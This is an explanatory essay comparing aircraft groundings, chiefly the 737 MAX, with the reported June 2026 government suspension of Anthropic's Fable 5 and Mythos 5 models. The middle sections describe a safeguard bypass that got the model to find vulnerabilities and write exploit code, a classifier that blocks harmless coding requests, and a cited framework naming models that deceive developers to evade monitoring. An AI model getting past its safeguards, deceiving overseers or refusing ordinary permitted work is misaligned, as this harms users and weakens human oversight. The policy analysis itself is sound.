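# Grounding aircraft and withdrawing AI models: where the comparison holds and where it fails

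## How aircraft are grounded and how AI models are withdrawn

A grounding is an order that forbids all aircraft of a given design or configuration to fly until the manufacturer and operators meet stated conditions. Aviation regulators issue one when a dangerous fault found in one aircraft probably exists in the others too. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), imposed its longest grounding of an airliner on the Boeing 737 MAX, which was kept out of service for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people.

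Some people want governments to have a power over AI models already in use that is similar to the power to ground aircraft. The closest AI equivalent to a grounding is a withdrawal, which cuts off access to a model for some or all users, temporarily or permanently. One example is the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the AI developer Anthropic. In both fields, people who lose access switch to another aircraft or model.

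### One design, many aircraft

An airline flies individual aircraft, each with its own serial number, operator and maintenance record. All the aircraft of one design in service make up a fleet. The regulator first approves the design, before any airline carries passengers in it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the type design consists of the drawings and specifications that define the aircraft's configuration, the information on dimensions, materials and processes that determines its strength, and its airworthiness limitations. It also includes any other data engineers need to judge later aircraft of the same type by comparison, which lets a regulator reason from one aircraft to the rest.

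The manufacturer submits the type design with test reports and calculations. If the FAA finds that the design meets the airworthiness rules and has no feature that makes it unsafe for its category, it issues a type certificate, which approves the design. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Type certificate* section, the certificate also includes the operating limitations and any special conditions on the product. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, in which the FAA confirms that the aircraft matches the approved design and is fit to fly.

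A bracket that cracks because one aircraft was badly repaired is a problem for that aircraft's owner, but if the design caused the crack, everyone who flies that type of aircraft has the problem.

### From a report to an order

The FAA usually handles shared faults with an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or restrict the affected aircraft. Under section 39.5 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* (14 CFR 39.5), the FAA must first find that a product has an unsafe condition and that others built to the same type design are likely to have it already or to develop it. Because "likely" is enough, the FAA can act on all aircraft of that type without finding the fault in each one, including those that have not yet developed cracks or wear.

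The process starts with a report. The holder of a type certificate must tell the FAA about certain failures within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred. The Code of Federal Regulations lists these failures, which include fires from a system failure, brake failures and flight-control malfunctions that interfere with normal control. Accident investigators and airlines supply other reports. FAA engineers then assess the risk and make the finding, which is the decision on whether the case passes the two-part test.

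Next, the agency specifies which aircraft the directive covers, by model or by serial number. It applies to every aircraft listed, even if someone has modified the area the directive addresses.

The FAA's *Types of Airworthiness Directives (ADs)* describes three forms the order can take. Normally the agency publishes a proposal, collects public comments and then issues a final rule. When the repair cannot wait for comments, it issues the rule first and takes comments afterward. In the most urgent cases it issues an emergency directive, which requires immediate action by owners and operators. According to the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives*, the agency sends the directive straight to all known owners and operators of affected US aircraft, by fax or letter if necessary. At first the directive binds only the people who receive it. Publication in the Federal Register, the government's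 daily journal, normally follows within 30 days and extends it to everyone.

Many directives let the fleet keep flying while the work is done, but a directive that requires the corrective action before further flight is in effect a grounding. In January 2024, for example, a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA issued an emergency directive grounding about 171 aircraft with a similar configuration, and the grounding lasted 20 days.

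Corrective action can mean inspections, new operating limits, or repairs. An owner may propose another way to deal with the fault if it gives an acceptable level of safety and the responsible FAA manager approves it. Anyone who flies without doing the work breaks the rule again with each flight, although an operator can usually get permission to fly the aircraft to a repair base. Verification follows the repair and covers both the changed design and the individual aircraft. The last step is return to service, when a grounded aircraft may fly again on stated evidence.

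### The 737 MAX, 2018 to 2020

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. In some maneuvers outside normal flight, this made the pilot's control column feel lighter than the certification rules allow. Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Whenever the aircraft met the oncoming air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

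The original version took that angle from a single sensor. According to the FAA's (2020) review summary, a sensor stuck at a false high reading would set off MCAS when it was not needed. The pilot could counter it with a trim switch on the control wheel, but MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. This could repeat until the crew no longer had enough control to pull up.

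Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. Indonesian investigators shared their first analysis of the flight recorder with the FAA on November 4. The agency assessed the risk the next day, and on November 7 it issued an emergency directive that covered every 737 MAX.

That directive required crews to follow a revised procedure for a stabilizer that moves on its own, but it did not ground the aircraft. On the flight just before the crash, another crew had met the same fault, switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely at its destination, and the FAA concluded that an average crew could do the same. The agency regarded the directive as a stopgap while Boeing rewrote the software. It kept to that plan after an internal analysis in December estimated that the flaw, if uncorrected, could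 cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes.

The FAA had found an unsafe condition four months before the grounding and responded by requiring a change to the flight manual. A directive's severity depends on what the regulator believes pilots can cope with, and in this case the FAA was wrong.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The next day the FAA sent other regulators a *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019). The notice covered 387 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft with 59 operators worldwide, including 74 on the US register. The FAA wrote that it had no data "to draw any conclusions or take any actions" about the similarities with the Lion Air crash.

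More than 40 countries banned the Boeing 737 MAX before the United States did, according to MIT Technology Review's *An emergency order has now grounded Boeing 737 Max jets in the US*. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft on March 11. Singapore, Australia, India, the United Kingdom and the European Union followed on March 12, and Canada on March 13. The EU's aviation agency called its decision precautionary. It had no direct access to the investigation, but two fatal accidents in under six months were very unusual for such a new aircraft. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) called the US decision a retreat from the FAA's earlier assurances that the aircraft was safe.

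The agency changed its position on March 13, after refined satellite tracking showed a flight path like Lion Air's and wreckage showed that the Ethiopian aircraft had been in a configuration that would have armed MCAS. It issued its grounding order, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the same day. The order rested on 49 U.S.C. 46105(c), a separate law from the one used for airworthiness directives, which lets the head of the FAA issue immediately effective orders in a safety emergency. The agency cited similarities that "warrant further investigation of the possibility of a shared cause" and did not have to prove a common cause.

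The order barred US operators from flying the 737 MAX anywhere and everyone else from flying it in US territory. Aircraft in the air could finish their flights but not take off again. The FAA could still permit aircraft to fly without passengers to storage or a repair base. Violators faced a civil penalty for each flight, and an airline could lose its operating certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The order would stand until the FAA rescinded or changed it. By March 18 all 387 aircraft were out of service.

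Boeing was already working on a software fix, and the FAA said in its March 11 notice that it expected to make the fix mandatory by the end of April 2019. That took until November 2020, largely because more problems emerged during the review. The early work dealt with when MCAS switched on and how it reset. A wider safety analysis then found a very unlikely failure of the flight control computer that would also have required pilots to react quickly. Boeing also found that some wiring did not meet the FAA's separation rules.

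The agency identified seven safety issues. One was that a warning that the two angle sensors disagreed, which Boeing had meant to be standard, worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator. Another concerned sensor repairs, because the replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft had a calibration error after an earlier repair. The new software compares both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. It allows MCAS to act only once per event and always leaves the pilot able to control the aircraft with the column alone.

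Verification of the 737 MAX redesign took about a year. The first round of failure testing ended in November 2019, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). Crews from four airlines took part in workload tests that December. FAA and Boeing pilots made the certification flights in the week of June 29, 2020, and auditors finished checking the software development process on September 14. Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and Europe tried out the new pilot training together, and a panel of experts who were not involved in the original certification reviewed the redesign. The FAA approved the design on November 17. The agency reports in the FAA summary that it worked more than 60,000 hours on the review.

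On November 18, 2020, the FAA lifted the emergency order and replaced it with a directive. In the lifting order, the FAA (2020) explained how it had returned to the two-part test. It had found a condition likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design, proposed a directive in August and considered the public's comments. Before issuing the final text, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the FAA received about 230 submissions, including one from families of people who died on the Ethiopian flight. Some commenters wanted Boeing to remove MCAS. The FAA replied that the redesigned aircraft met its safety standards whether or not MCAS was working.

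The directive identified the aircraft by their production line numbers. Before the aircraft could carry passengers again, operators had to install new flight-control and display software, reroute wiring, adopt new crew procedures, test each aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors and take each aircraft on a readiness flight. Pilots at US airlines had to complete special training, partly in a simulator. For new 737 MAXs built during the grounding, the FAA itself inspected each aircraft in person and issued the airworthiness certificates.

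Lifting the order therefore did not immediately return any aircraft to service, as the FAA (2021) stressed in its public updates. It also did not bind other countries, since each country decides whether the aircraft on its own register may fly. US airlines resumed passenger flights in December 2020, Canada and Europe cleared the aircraft by the end of January 2021, and China's order lasted until January 2023.

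### What a deployed AI model consists of

The core of an AI model is its weights, the numbers that training produces. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, stored as ordinary computer files. Anyone who has these files and enough computing power can run the model.

To offer a model to the public, a developer loads copies of its weights onto many servers, which are computers with specialized chips in one or more data centers. When a user types a question, the service sends it to one of these servers along with system instructions. The developer, or a business that has built a product on the model, writes these instructions to specify what role the model should play and what it should avoid. The model may also be able to use other programs, called tools, such as a web search, a code runner, or a company's customer database.

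Some of a model's safeguards are in its weights, because developers train it to refuse certain requests. Others are safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards.

All these parts together produce what the user sees, so a fault can be in any of them. Suppose a model gives someone working instructions for breaking into the controls of a water pump. Its training to refuse may have been weak, a business may have written system instructions telling it to help with any security question, or the phrasing may have been missing from the classifier's training data. If the model then attempted the break-in itself, someone had also given it a tool with internet access. Each of these problems has its own fix, and only weak training calls for new model weights. Developers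 can often change the other parts without changing the model's name or version number.

How a model can be withdrawn depends as much on who holds its weights as on where the fault is. Users reach a hosted model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, over a network, while its developer or a cloud company keeps the weights. Some hosted models run on several cloud companies' systems as well as the developer's own, so more than one firm may have to act to end access everywhere. Anyone can download, copy, modify and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models or those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. A person who runs such a model can leave out the classifier, or retrain the weights until the model stops refusing. Many companies also sell hosted access to open-weight models, so the same model can be available both ways.

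### Withdrawal, restriction and rollback

When a hosted model is withdrawn, the servers stop answering requests for it, either from everyone or from a particular group, such as users in one country. Developers also retire old models this way, even when nothing is wrong with them, on dates announced in advance and often to free up chips for newer models.

A restriction keeps the model available but limits what users can do with it. The developer might use a classifier to block a whole subject, or disconnect a tool. The FAA's first directive on the 737 MAX was also a restriction, since it changed procedures but let the aircraft keep flying.

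A rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one. Users still have a service, and many may not notice the change. The rollback only helps if the developer has kept the earlier version ready to run and that version does not have the same fault.

With an open-weight model, the developer can take down its own download page and publish a corrected version. People who already have the old weights decide for themselves whether to switch.

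The table puts each step of a grounding beside its nearest counterpart for the two kinds of model. "None" marks a step without one.

| Step | Aircraft | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Manufacturer reports listed failures within 24 hours | Developer's monitoring; reports from users and researchers | Reports from users and researchers |
| Finding | Regulator applies the two-part test or declares an emergency | Developer or government judges the risk | Developer or government judges the risk |
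| List of affected aircraft | Models, serial numbers or line numbers | Server and customer records of the developer and cloud companies | None |
| Order | Directive or emergency order | Withdrawal or restriction | None for copies people already hold |
| Corrective action | New software, wiring and crew procedures | New classifier, instructions or weights; rollback | Corrected version, which users may ignore |
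| Verification of the design | Regulator finds that the changed design meets its rules | Tests by the developer or outside evaluators | Tests by the developer or outside evaluators |
| Verification of each aircraft | Sensor test and readiness flight | None | None |
| Return to service | Regulator lifts the order; pilots complete training; other countries decide for themselves | Developer restores access | None |

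## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government for the first time forced a company to take AI models offline that the public was already using. Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer on the evening of June 12. Some customers got Mythos 5 back two weeks later, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Much of the public record comes from Anthropic, but reporters obtained the government's letters, and officials gave the press their own account.

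### One model, two products

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had classifiers that screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on its answers. When a classifier was triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

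Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a program that lets companies responsible for important software and infrastructure look for flaws in their own systems before attackers find them.

Anthropic separated the two because the model is very good at finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Before the launch, it paid outside testers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks many forbidden abilities. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic wrote at the launch that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone used them widely.

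The government knew the release was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had given notice several times and heard no objection. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved it days earlier. Whatever form it took, this approval was not comparable to an aircraft type certificate, because an executive order of June 2 had only called for a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government new models up to 30 days before release.

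Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. The Pentagon had labeled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The two sides had also quarreled about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the administration approved a list of 111 organizations and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off that firm's access soon after the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, so the bypass that Amazon found was probably not the only reason for the order.

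### The Amazon report and the letter of June 12

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 when its researchers found a way past the model's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic first. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about another matter, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the concern extended to advanced models from every developer, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

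On June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no details. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick used export controls, which require a company to get a license before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. The license requirement covered transfers "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The stated reason was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk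 of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

The document was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it needs a license, without having to make a public rule first. Lawyers dispute whether the bureau's powers cover remote use of a model.

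The letter did not forbid Americans to use either model. But US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. The ban therefore covered a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Chicago and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as well as a customer in Toronto. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. So it shut off both models for everyone, the full withdrawal officials had asked for that afternoon, and left its other models running.

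### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the problem?

David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports this post along with the accounts of senior officials, who called the order a last resort. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking similarly said that Anthropic first answered that the bypass was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the matter.

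Some of this disagreement disappears if the two demands are taken separately. Amodei almost certainly resisted withdrawing the model. Politico reported this, and Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It is much less clear whether Amodei refused to repair the fault. Sacks, in his post, and unnamed officials claimed that he did, but unnamed people on the other side disputed it.

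If the Anthropic source is right about the deadline, there was also no time for a repair. Security experts quoted in The Irish Times expected that fixing this type of problem would take weeks, which left withdrawal as the only way to comply with "fix it or withdraw it".

The two sides also disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Sacks said it made a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

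Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it had some outside support. It had shown the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris called the order misguided and described the behavior as ordinary defensive work. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Their support is weaker evidence about the bypass itself because, according to Moussouris, the signatories she knew had not read the Amazon paper.

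In response to the comparison with other models, an administration official told Axios that rival models were not national security threats because they fell below the level Mythos had set. On this view, the vulnerabilities Amazon found matter less than what the same model could do if someone got further past its safeguards. Showing that weaker models can match one harmless result does not address that concern, which depends on how far the bypass could be extended. Anthropic's evidence on that point was that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

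Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but it could not establish what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks.

### From shutdown to return

Anthropic flew senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

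The models were still offline on June 18, though some minor websites give that as the date they came back. That day four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about "the model's continued unavailability" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

The first real change came on June 26, when Lutnick wrote in a second letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. An annex named more than 100 US companies and government agencies. The permission also covered foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5.

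The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That order makes sense if the government mainly cared about who was using the model, because it could name every organization that would receive Mythos 5, which nobody could do for Fable 5. The order would be strange if the bypass had been the whole problem.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

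Fable 5 was available again worldwide on July 1 through Anthropic's services, and access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds was to follow. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organizations while Anthropic and the government discussed access for the other Glasswing members, including those abroad.

### What Anthropic changed

The main technical change was a new safety classifier, trained to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that technique over 99% of the time. When a request does get through, Anthropic expects the answer to lack the detail an attacker would need. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, as before. The 99% figure is Anthropic's own and does not measure how well Fable 5 resists other jailbreaks.

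Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Moussouris predicted in June that any attempt to remove the behavior would make the model worse for defenders, and in July complained about "trigger-happy guardrails". Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce false alarms.

Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing group, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic's summary of this government test, the researchers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

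Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share the safeguards it builds in response, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also set up a program for outsiders to report jailbreaks and began drafting a shared scale for rating jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

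These changes are hard to match to the danger Lutnick had named. The June 12 letter was about foreign military intelligence, but foreign users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. Lutnick said publicly that BIS had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* said it was still unclear which changes had met the department's concerns, particularly about access by foreign nationals.

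### The suspension beside a grounding

The FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX was public and gave its reasons, while Lutnick's order was a private letter to one company. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the public could read the letter only after Bloomberg published it on June 16, and even then it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The FAA had not proved a common cause either when it acted, but outsiders could examine and dispute its reasons.

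An airworthiness directive also requires an unsafe condition that the rest of the fleet is likely to share. Every user of Fable 5 reaches the same weights and classifiers, so they would all share any fault in them. The unsafe condition itself is harder to identify. If it was the bypass, that does not explain the order against Mythos 5, whose users already had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. If it was the underlying model's abilities, the new classifier did not remove them. If it was the particular output Amazon obtained, other companies' models had the same fault and stayed online. The House members asked Lutnick whether the department had tested all models against the same standard.

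Most plausibly, officials were worried about the combination of a very capable model, safeguards with a known flaw, and users nobody could identify. That is a coherent reason to act, but Lutnick never set it out in a form that other developers could use to check their own models.

The government's testers and the official who gave the order belonged to the same department. The FAA likewise certifies the designs it may later ground, but for the MAX it also brought in outside experts and foreign regulators. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. He denied that the order was based on a phone call and pointed to "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. If Anthropic's summary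 is accurate, CAISI thought highly even of the safeguards in place when the order came.

Aviation regulators usually allow the work needed to repair a grounded aircraft. The FAA, for example, could let a grounded MAX fly empty to a repair base. Lutnick's first letter, however, barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models along with everyone else. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that controls of this kind could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the ban on Mythos 5.

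The June 12 letter set no technical conditions for the models' return. Anthropic could apply for licenses through a government website, and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026). One official said a patch could end the standoff, while others reportedly demanded safeguards that could not be bypassed. The House members asked what the criteria were and who would decide.

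The FAA's emergency order on the MAX was also open-ended at first, but the directive that replaced it specified the repairs every operator had to make. The two sides negotiated the terms for Fable 5 in private, and the public learned of them when the controls ended. Most of the terms are promises about Anthropic's future conduct, so even a rival that copied the new classifier would not know whether it could face a similar order.

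The FAA's order allowed 60 days for a court challenge. The reported terms of Lutnick's letter covered how to apply for a license but included no comparable way to contest the order. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada still sued on June 23, a week before Lutnick withdrew the controls.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but argued that it should do so through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on frontier model releases. In the meantime, he said, companies knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path in the June executive order.

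## Three views on how far the comparison holds

On June 10, 2026, two days before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, Dario Amodei published an essay asking for the government to have that kind of legal power. He wanted regulation modeled on the FAA. Skeptics reply that an AI model is software, which its developer can repair while people keep using it. A third group wants the government to follow an orderly procedure, much like the one for grounding aircraft, but to have milder options than a full shutdown.

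Of the main writers on each side, only Amodei argues by comparison with aircraft. The others start from software security or national security. Their proposals are still relevant to the comparison because, like a grounding, they deal with a dangerous fault found in a product already in use.

### Overseeing AI models like aircraft

Amodei did not always want binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the dangers were still too vague in 2023 and 2024, and that early laws would probably have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the main risks. Anthropic had run into these problems with its own voluntary safety policy. So the company backed laws that required developers to disclose their tests and report serious incidents.

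Amodei changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary published alongside the essay, says that the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei thinks biological risks may soon follow.

He compares today's frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy depends on but which can kill many people if they are badly designed or operated. He wants developers to put frontier models through technical tests and audits, and he wants releases "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety" if the models fall short. Most of that resembles the FAA's certification of a new design, and only the word "reversed" covers a model that people are already using.

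The rules in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A developer would also have to earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

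Developers would test their models for these risks, publish the results and hire an independent evaluator to review them. They would have 15 days to report a critical incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. An aircraft manufacturer has 24 hours to report a listed failure.

Anthropic offers policymakers several enforcement options. Under one, a government agency could act if required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or biased or lacked enough time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from releasing more models or, "in extreme cases", restrict models already in use.

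The same menu includes several limits on the agency. Lawmakers could make it go to court for every remedy, with a fast track or temporary orders for imminent dangers. They could require it to treat equally capable models alike, an issue the four House members later raised with Lutnick. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. That would differ greatly from aviation, where FAA engineers make the finding themselves. Under this rule, an AI regulator that spotted a danger the evaluator had missed could not act on it directly.

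Copies of a model are more alike than aircraft of the same design, which may be the best argument for Amodei's comparison, though he leaves it out. The FAA can ground a whole fleet because the aircraft share a design, but they also differ in age, wear and repair history. Every 737 MAX had the flawed MCAS software, yet the Lion Air crash also required a badly calibrated sensor on that one aircraft. Copies of a model have identical weights, so if one has a weakness, they all do, and a regulator does not need to estimate how likely the others are to share it.

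A sensor failure also triggers a fault on only one aircraft at a time, while a jailbreak posted online can work against every copy of a model the same day. This reasoning is strongest for faults in the weights. Classifiers, system instructions and tools can differ between services, so a fault in those may affect only some users.

Anthropic would have to obey these rules, but so would its largest competitors. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, expected critics to accuse the company of wanting strict rules that lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The spending and revenue thresholds partly answer that criticism by sparing small firms, but a growing start-up would still bear the full cost of compliance as soon as it crossed a threshold.

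Other leading developers have asked for less. OpenAI published its own blueprint on June 2, which Khan (2026) reviewed clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank. OpenAI proposed a mandatory government evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluator missed its deadline.

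Khan also points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or AI systems' ability to speed up their own development. This is a problem for Amodei's proposal too, since both are among Anthropic's four risks. FAA engineers check an aircraft against detailed airworthiness rules, but an AI regulator would have to decide whether to block a model without an accepted test for these two risks.

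By October Anthropic was asking for a much narrower power. It had given members of Congress a draft bill, which Politico obtained. A company spokesperson said the draft represented the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only over an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The FAA's two-part test does not require imminent danger or a minimum number of deaths, so a fault that threatens the occupants of a four-seat aircraft is enough for a directive.

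Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that to block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which must weigh the harm to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. Hashim sees the bill as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after a capricious government singled it out.

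Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the thresholds came from California law and conceded that it may be time to reconsider them. Hashim's explanation is plausible, but the framework already contained most of these limits before the June order. Anthropic wanted limits on the power from the start, and having it used against the company seems to have made Anthropic want more of them.

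### Treating faults as software flaws

Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, wants the government to handle jailbreaks the way researchers usually handle security holes in web browsers. A researcher who finds one tells the maker privately and allows some time for a fix before publishing the details, and people keep using the browser in the meantime. Under this approach, officials would have shown Anthropic the Fable 5 jailbreak in confidence and given it a fixed period to patch the safeguards and verify the fix. Regulators would have gone further only if that failed.

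She also wants a public rating system for jailbreaks, modeled on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalog of software flaws, so that "severe risk" means the same thing to regulators, developers and outside researchers.

Maldonado writes for the Center for Data Innovation. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund. She worries mainly about the commercial and strategic effects of the June shutdown. Foreign customers learned from it that Washington can cut off American AI without warning, which she calls a gift to Chinese developers of open-weight models.

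The general case against the aviation comparison goes further than her article. Aircraft faults kill people despite the crew's best efforts, but a jailbreak does harm only when somebody sets out to misuse the model. The behavior at issue can also be valuable. Maldonado notes that defenders use the same techniques as attackers to find software flaws, whereas nobody benefits from an aircraft that pushes its own nose down.

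A second difficulty is deciding what would count as fixed. Boeing could build a 737 MAX that met the FAA's rules, but no AI developer knows how to build safeguards that nobody can bypass. If a known bypass were enough to withdraw a model, every model would stay withdrawn permanently. Software makers accept that flaws will keep appearing, and they compete on how quickly they repair them.

An airline that grounds its 737 MAX aircraft can put passengers on other aircraft that a regulator has certified, but someone who loses access to Fable 5 may switch to an open-weight model. Maldonado describes these as "models no U.S. authority can patch, monitor, or switch off". She would therefore require the government to show, before restricting an American hosted model, that open-weight and foreign models do not already have the dangerous ability.

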